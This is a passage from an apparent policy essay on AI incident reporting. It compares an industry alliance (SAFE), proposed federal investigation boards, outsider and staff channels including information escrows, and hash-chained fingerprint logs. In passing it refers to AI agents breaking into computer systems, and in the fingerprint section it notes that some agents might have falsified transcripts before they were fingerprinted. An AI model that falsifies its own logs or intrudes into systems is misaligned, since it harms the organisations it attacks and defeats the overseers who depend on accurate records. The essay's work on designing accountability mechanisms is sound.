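| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

If OpenAI had been a member and the deadline had been counted from August 12, by which time its security team had recorded the Medicare breach, its confidential report would have been due on August 18, more than three weeks before it told the Australian agency. The deadline for telling the public is less strict because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, it is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit could probably cite a legal constraint to delay disclosure.

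Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of what each agent did, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness, the software through which a model acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But the NTSB takes the recorder after a plane crash. Under the draft, as Axios describes it, members would only have to preserve their evidence, so SAFE would hold the report while the member kept the original logs.

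SAFE would probably not be independent of its members. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor will control the findings, but the members could still control them together. The alliance itself would analyse the reports, according to SiliconANGLE, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Nvidia also had a political motive. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company was trying to "get in front of" the discussion about new laws, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Boitano said the designers had modelled SAFE on NASA's custody of pilots' reports, but it looks more like INPO, the nuclear industry's own reviewer.

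Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported an airspace violation to NASA, also thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The organisation involved could correct errors and point out risks, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

SAFE has one useful check on developers leaving out incidents. It invites cloud providers, infrastructure operators and independent researchers to take part as well as developers, so the victim of an intrusion could report it even if the developer did not. Hugging Face could have done this in July. The check fails if the victim doesn't notice the intrusion, as happened at the two organisations that Anthropic first reached about the Claude intrusions.

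Members would gain little by reporting, because SAFE offers no safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that disclose incidents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that have volunteered to join an alliance are unlikely to be the most reluctant. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, and pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot files a report. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

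SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as open for comment, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted it since. In October, Tech.eu reported that the alliance had more than 100 members, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Weatherford said hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. But even a very large alliance would miss most of the incidents that prompted it if OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out.

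### A federal investigator

A public investigator would not need developers to volunteer information. On September 24, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations similar to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could subpoena evidence but would have no regulatory power. The board would publish its findings and recommendations, and it could examine failures by companies and in government oversight. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

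In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed a different board. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would put it inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, but does not mention a subpoena power. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases, and a majority of members would have to vote to open one.

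With a subpoena, an investigator could have obtained OpenAI's internal messages about the decision on June 27 and questioned the staff involved. An employer would find it harder to justify dismissing an employee for answering a subpoena, because the law requires an answer. The developer would keep the originals until the board demanded them, and the public would read the board's report but not necessarily the evidence.

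Neither board would necessarily have investigated the Hugging Face breach. Markey's board would focus on federal civilian systems and other systems that support critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether a website for sharing AI models counts. The ROOT CAUSE board could choose to investigate the breach as a major incident linked to AI, but would not have to.

A board also cannot investigate an incident it has not heard about, and an intrusion is easier to hide than an airline crash. Markey's bill would create a voluntary system for organisations and individuals to report near misses anonymously. This might help with incidents that several people know about, but it would not require a company to tell the board about a breach recorded only in its own logs.

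*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes changes that would fill some of these gaps. Kara recommends that developers report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and that the law require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI had notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the European rules did not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

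Kara would also have the law specify what data developers must preserve, because investigators cannot obtain logs that nobody kept, even with a subpoena. Another recommendation is to make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face could not do when it first announced the breach. After an investigation, a developer would have to plan repairs, and the authorities would check that it had made them. This would go beyond the powers of the NTSB, which cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

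Kara recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A trial makes sense because the right terms are hard to know in advance. Waiving fines may not be enough for a developer that mainly fears bad publicity, while broad immunity could let developers escape responsibility for reckless tests. The waiver for American pilots, which excludes deliberate violations and recent offenders, is a possible compromise.

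**Expertise.** Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, which can pay far more than a government can. METR and Redwood's three investigators needed one of OpenAI's models to get through the data on the Hugging Face breach. The NTSB deals with a similar shortage by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to investigations it leads. This gives the companies some influence, but they cannot choose the questions. A separate House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA recruit AI specialists from laboratories, universities and private companies.

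Investigations can also be slow. The NTSB took about a year to publish its final report on the Washington collision. In that time, an AI developer might replace the model involved in an incident. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route within six weeks. An AI investigator could do the same if the developer had to keep the model available for tests.

A board that collects detailed accounts of how AI agents break into computers would be an attractive target for hackers. It would also learn trade secrets and methods that could help other developers build more dangerous models. These are good reasons to delay or redact parts of a public report, but not to exempt the developer from investigation. A harder problem is that a plaintiff might use the report in court. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The ROOT CAUSE Act offers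 weaker protection, stating only that the board's reviews would not assign liability.

**Capture.** An investigator can become too close to the industry or to the government that appoints it. CISA depends on voluntary cooperation from many of the companies it would investigate, and a board within the agency might hesitate to criticise CISA's mistakes. Japan's nuclear safety agency faced a similar conflict because it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

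The United States has already tried a weaker version of this idea. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, set up a Cyber Safety Review Board with members from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, but it reported in 2024 that Microsoft had corrected its public explanation of a Chinese hack only after repeated questions from the board, and months after learning that the explanation was inaccurate. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

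Senate confirmation might give Markey's board more authority but would not guarantee its independence. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chairman, whom the Senate had confirmed.

Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The subject is likely to return because House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

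### Reports from outsiders and staff

An investigator would hear about more incidents if people outside the developer's management could report them. In July 2026, three researchers released FLARE-AI, a free system through which anyone can report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people usually report a flaw to only one company, even when it affects several. FLARE-AI is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it was released.

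The AI Incident Database is more open. Members of the public submit accounts of harm, editors filter them and anyone can read the results. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not AI developers. Many of its entries rely on news stories, so it is a poor way to discover an intrusion that nobody has made public.

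Reports from outsiders can still reveal what the main source leaves out. In the research on wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, so that each has a suitable way to report.

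The people who know most about an unpublished AI incident are usually the developer's staff, who may fear losing their jobs if they report it. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way to reduce this kind of fear in *Information Escrows* (2012). Someone deposits a confidential complaint with an intermediary, which passes it to an authority only if a condition is met, such as a second complaint about the same person. They had in mind problems like sexual harassment, where each victim may be unwilling to accuse a powerful person alone.

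An AI engineer could use an escrow in the same way. Suppose that each employee who knows about an incident has a 5% chance of reporting it openly, but a 30% chance of depositing a complaint that will stay secret until a colleague deposits one too. If n employees know about the incident and decide independently, the chance that at least two deposit a complaint is

1 − 0.7ⁿ − n × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

| Employees who know | Chance that someone reports openly | Chance that the escrow releases the complaints |
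|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 85% |

In this example, an escrow doubles the chance of a report when five people know about the incident, but does not help when only one does. It would therefore work better for an incident that several staff investigated, like the one at OpenAI on June 27, than for a secret that only one engineer discovers. The example assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic because colleagues who have just seen someone lose a job may all stay silent.

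Matching complaints is also harder for AI incidents, because two engineers may describe the same intrusion quite differently, whereas two people accusing the same manager can both give a name. The intermediary would therefore need technical staff or a form with fields for the model, the date and the system affected. It would also need a way to act on a single complaint in an emergency, since an agent may do a great deal of damage before a second complaint arrives.

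Depositing a complaint with a private escrow would give staff secrecy, but not necessarily legal protection. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover such deposits, so a developer might still treat one as a leak. A state could solve this by making the attorney general's office the intermediary, but some employees might then worry about starting a prosecution.

None of these channels gives an outsider the developer's logs. An employee can describe what the logs contained, but an investigator would have to get them from the developer, which might have altered them by then.

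### A numbered fingerprint for every report

Cryptography can make such alterations visible without the developer having to show anyone its reports in advance. Suppose a developer numbers its incident reports and finishes report 112 on March 3. It runs the text through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly write a second report with the same fingerprint.

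That day, the developer sends the number and the fingerprint to a log that an outside organisation runs. The log adds the date and publishes the entry. The developer keeps the report itself, so the log reveals no trade secrets or security flaws. (A short report, such as "no incidents in February", would be easy to guess and check against the fingerprint. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to each report and keeps it with the text.)

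The log's operator could also cheat, for example by changing a date to help the developer. To make this difficult, the fingerprint for each new entry also covers the one before:

Eₙ = H(Eₙ₋₁, number, date, fingerprint of report)

where Eₙ is the new entry's fingerprint and H is the hash function. If the operator changes an old entry, all the later ones change too, and anyone who has saved a copy of the log can tell. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of chain for dating documents in 1991.

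In June, an auditor asks the developer for every report from early March and compares the reports with the log:

| Report | Entry in the log | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | March 3 | The original | The text existed by March 3 and has not changed |
| 113 | March 5 | A version that leaves out a failed alarm | The text differs from the one filed |
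| 114 | None | Nothing | The developer skipped a number and must explain why |
| 115 | March 9 | Nothing | A report existed, but the developer has lost or withheld it |
| No number | None | Nothing | Nothing, even if staff saw an incident and never wrote it up |

Nobody can recover the missing text of report 115 from the log, because a fingerprint can't be turned back into a document. To make recovery possible, the developer would also have to deposit an encrypted copy with an outsider. Someone other than the developer would need to have the key, because the developer could lose the key as easily as the report.

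The last row, an incident that staff never record, is a more basic limitation. The next incident they do write up becomes report 116, so the numbering shows no gap. A false report also passes every check as long as nobody changes it. If Cruise had lodged the fingerprint of its first crash report, the log would have proved that Cruise had written the report by October 3, but not that it left out the dragging. The log gives only the latest date a report could have been written, since a developer could write it weeks after the incident, or write it early and lodge it late.

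It would therefore help to lodge fingerprints of the raw logs as well, automatically and often. This would have exposed Chubu Electric when it overwrote earthquake data after its regulator started asking questions. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so fingerprinting each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would require only about 15 gigabytes of storage. But if an agent falsifies a transcript before the software computes the fingerprint, as some of OpenAI's agents might have been able to do, the fingerprint will match the false version.

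An honest developer would gain a way to defend itself. For example, a dated fingerprint of the revised plan for Study 329 could have settled the dispute over when GSK's staff added the four extra outcomes. Developers' lawyers might still object, because numbering makes it harder for a report to go missing before a lawsuit. If filing were voluntary, they might advise staff to write fewer reports.

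### How the designs differ

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems on seven dimensions, which make up the first seven rows of this table. The last two rows cover custody of evidence and the check on omission, which are not separate dimensions in their framework.

| | SAFE | Federal board | Outsider and staff channels | Fingerprint log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with some public accountability | Learning; accountability for an escrow | Accountability |
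| Who reports to whom | Members to the alliance | Witnesses and companies to the board | Public or staff to developers, a database or an escrow | Developer to an outside log |
| Type of incident | Security | Security | Safety, rights or security | Any |
| Level of risk | Near misses and harm | Near misses and major incidents | Flaws, near misses and harm | Whatever the developer records |
| Enforcement | Voluntary membership | Subpoenas in Markey's bill; voluntary near-miss reports | Voluntary | Voluntary unless a law requires it |
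| Anonymity | Confidential | Anonymous near-miss reports; public findings | Varies; an escrow is confidential until complaints match | Developer named, text secret |
| Action after a report | Sharing lessons and warning victims | Investigation and public recommendations | Forwarding or publication | Audit |
| Who keeps the raw logs | Member | Developer, until the board demands them | Developer | Developer |
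| Check on omission | Reports from victims | Subpoena, once the board knows of an incident | Separate accounts from other people | Missing numbers |

In every column, the developer keeps the raw logs, at least at first. An outsider who wants to verify a report therefore depends on the developer having kept those logs intact, unless the law requires preservation or the developer has deposited fingerprints of them.

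Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for learning and accountability because the two goals conflict. But the systems can still interfere with each other. For example, if a federal board could subpoena the confidential reports that member companies had sent to SAFE, those companies would have a reason to tell SAFE less.

Congress could avoid this by following the FAA's rule for pilots, which protects a pilot's report but not evidence from other sources. Congress could shield what a developer tells SAFE and still let the board demand the developer's original logs and question its staff.
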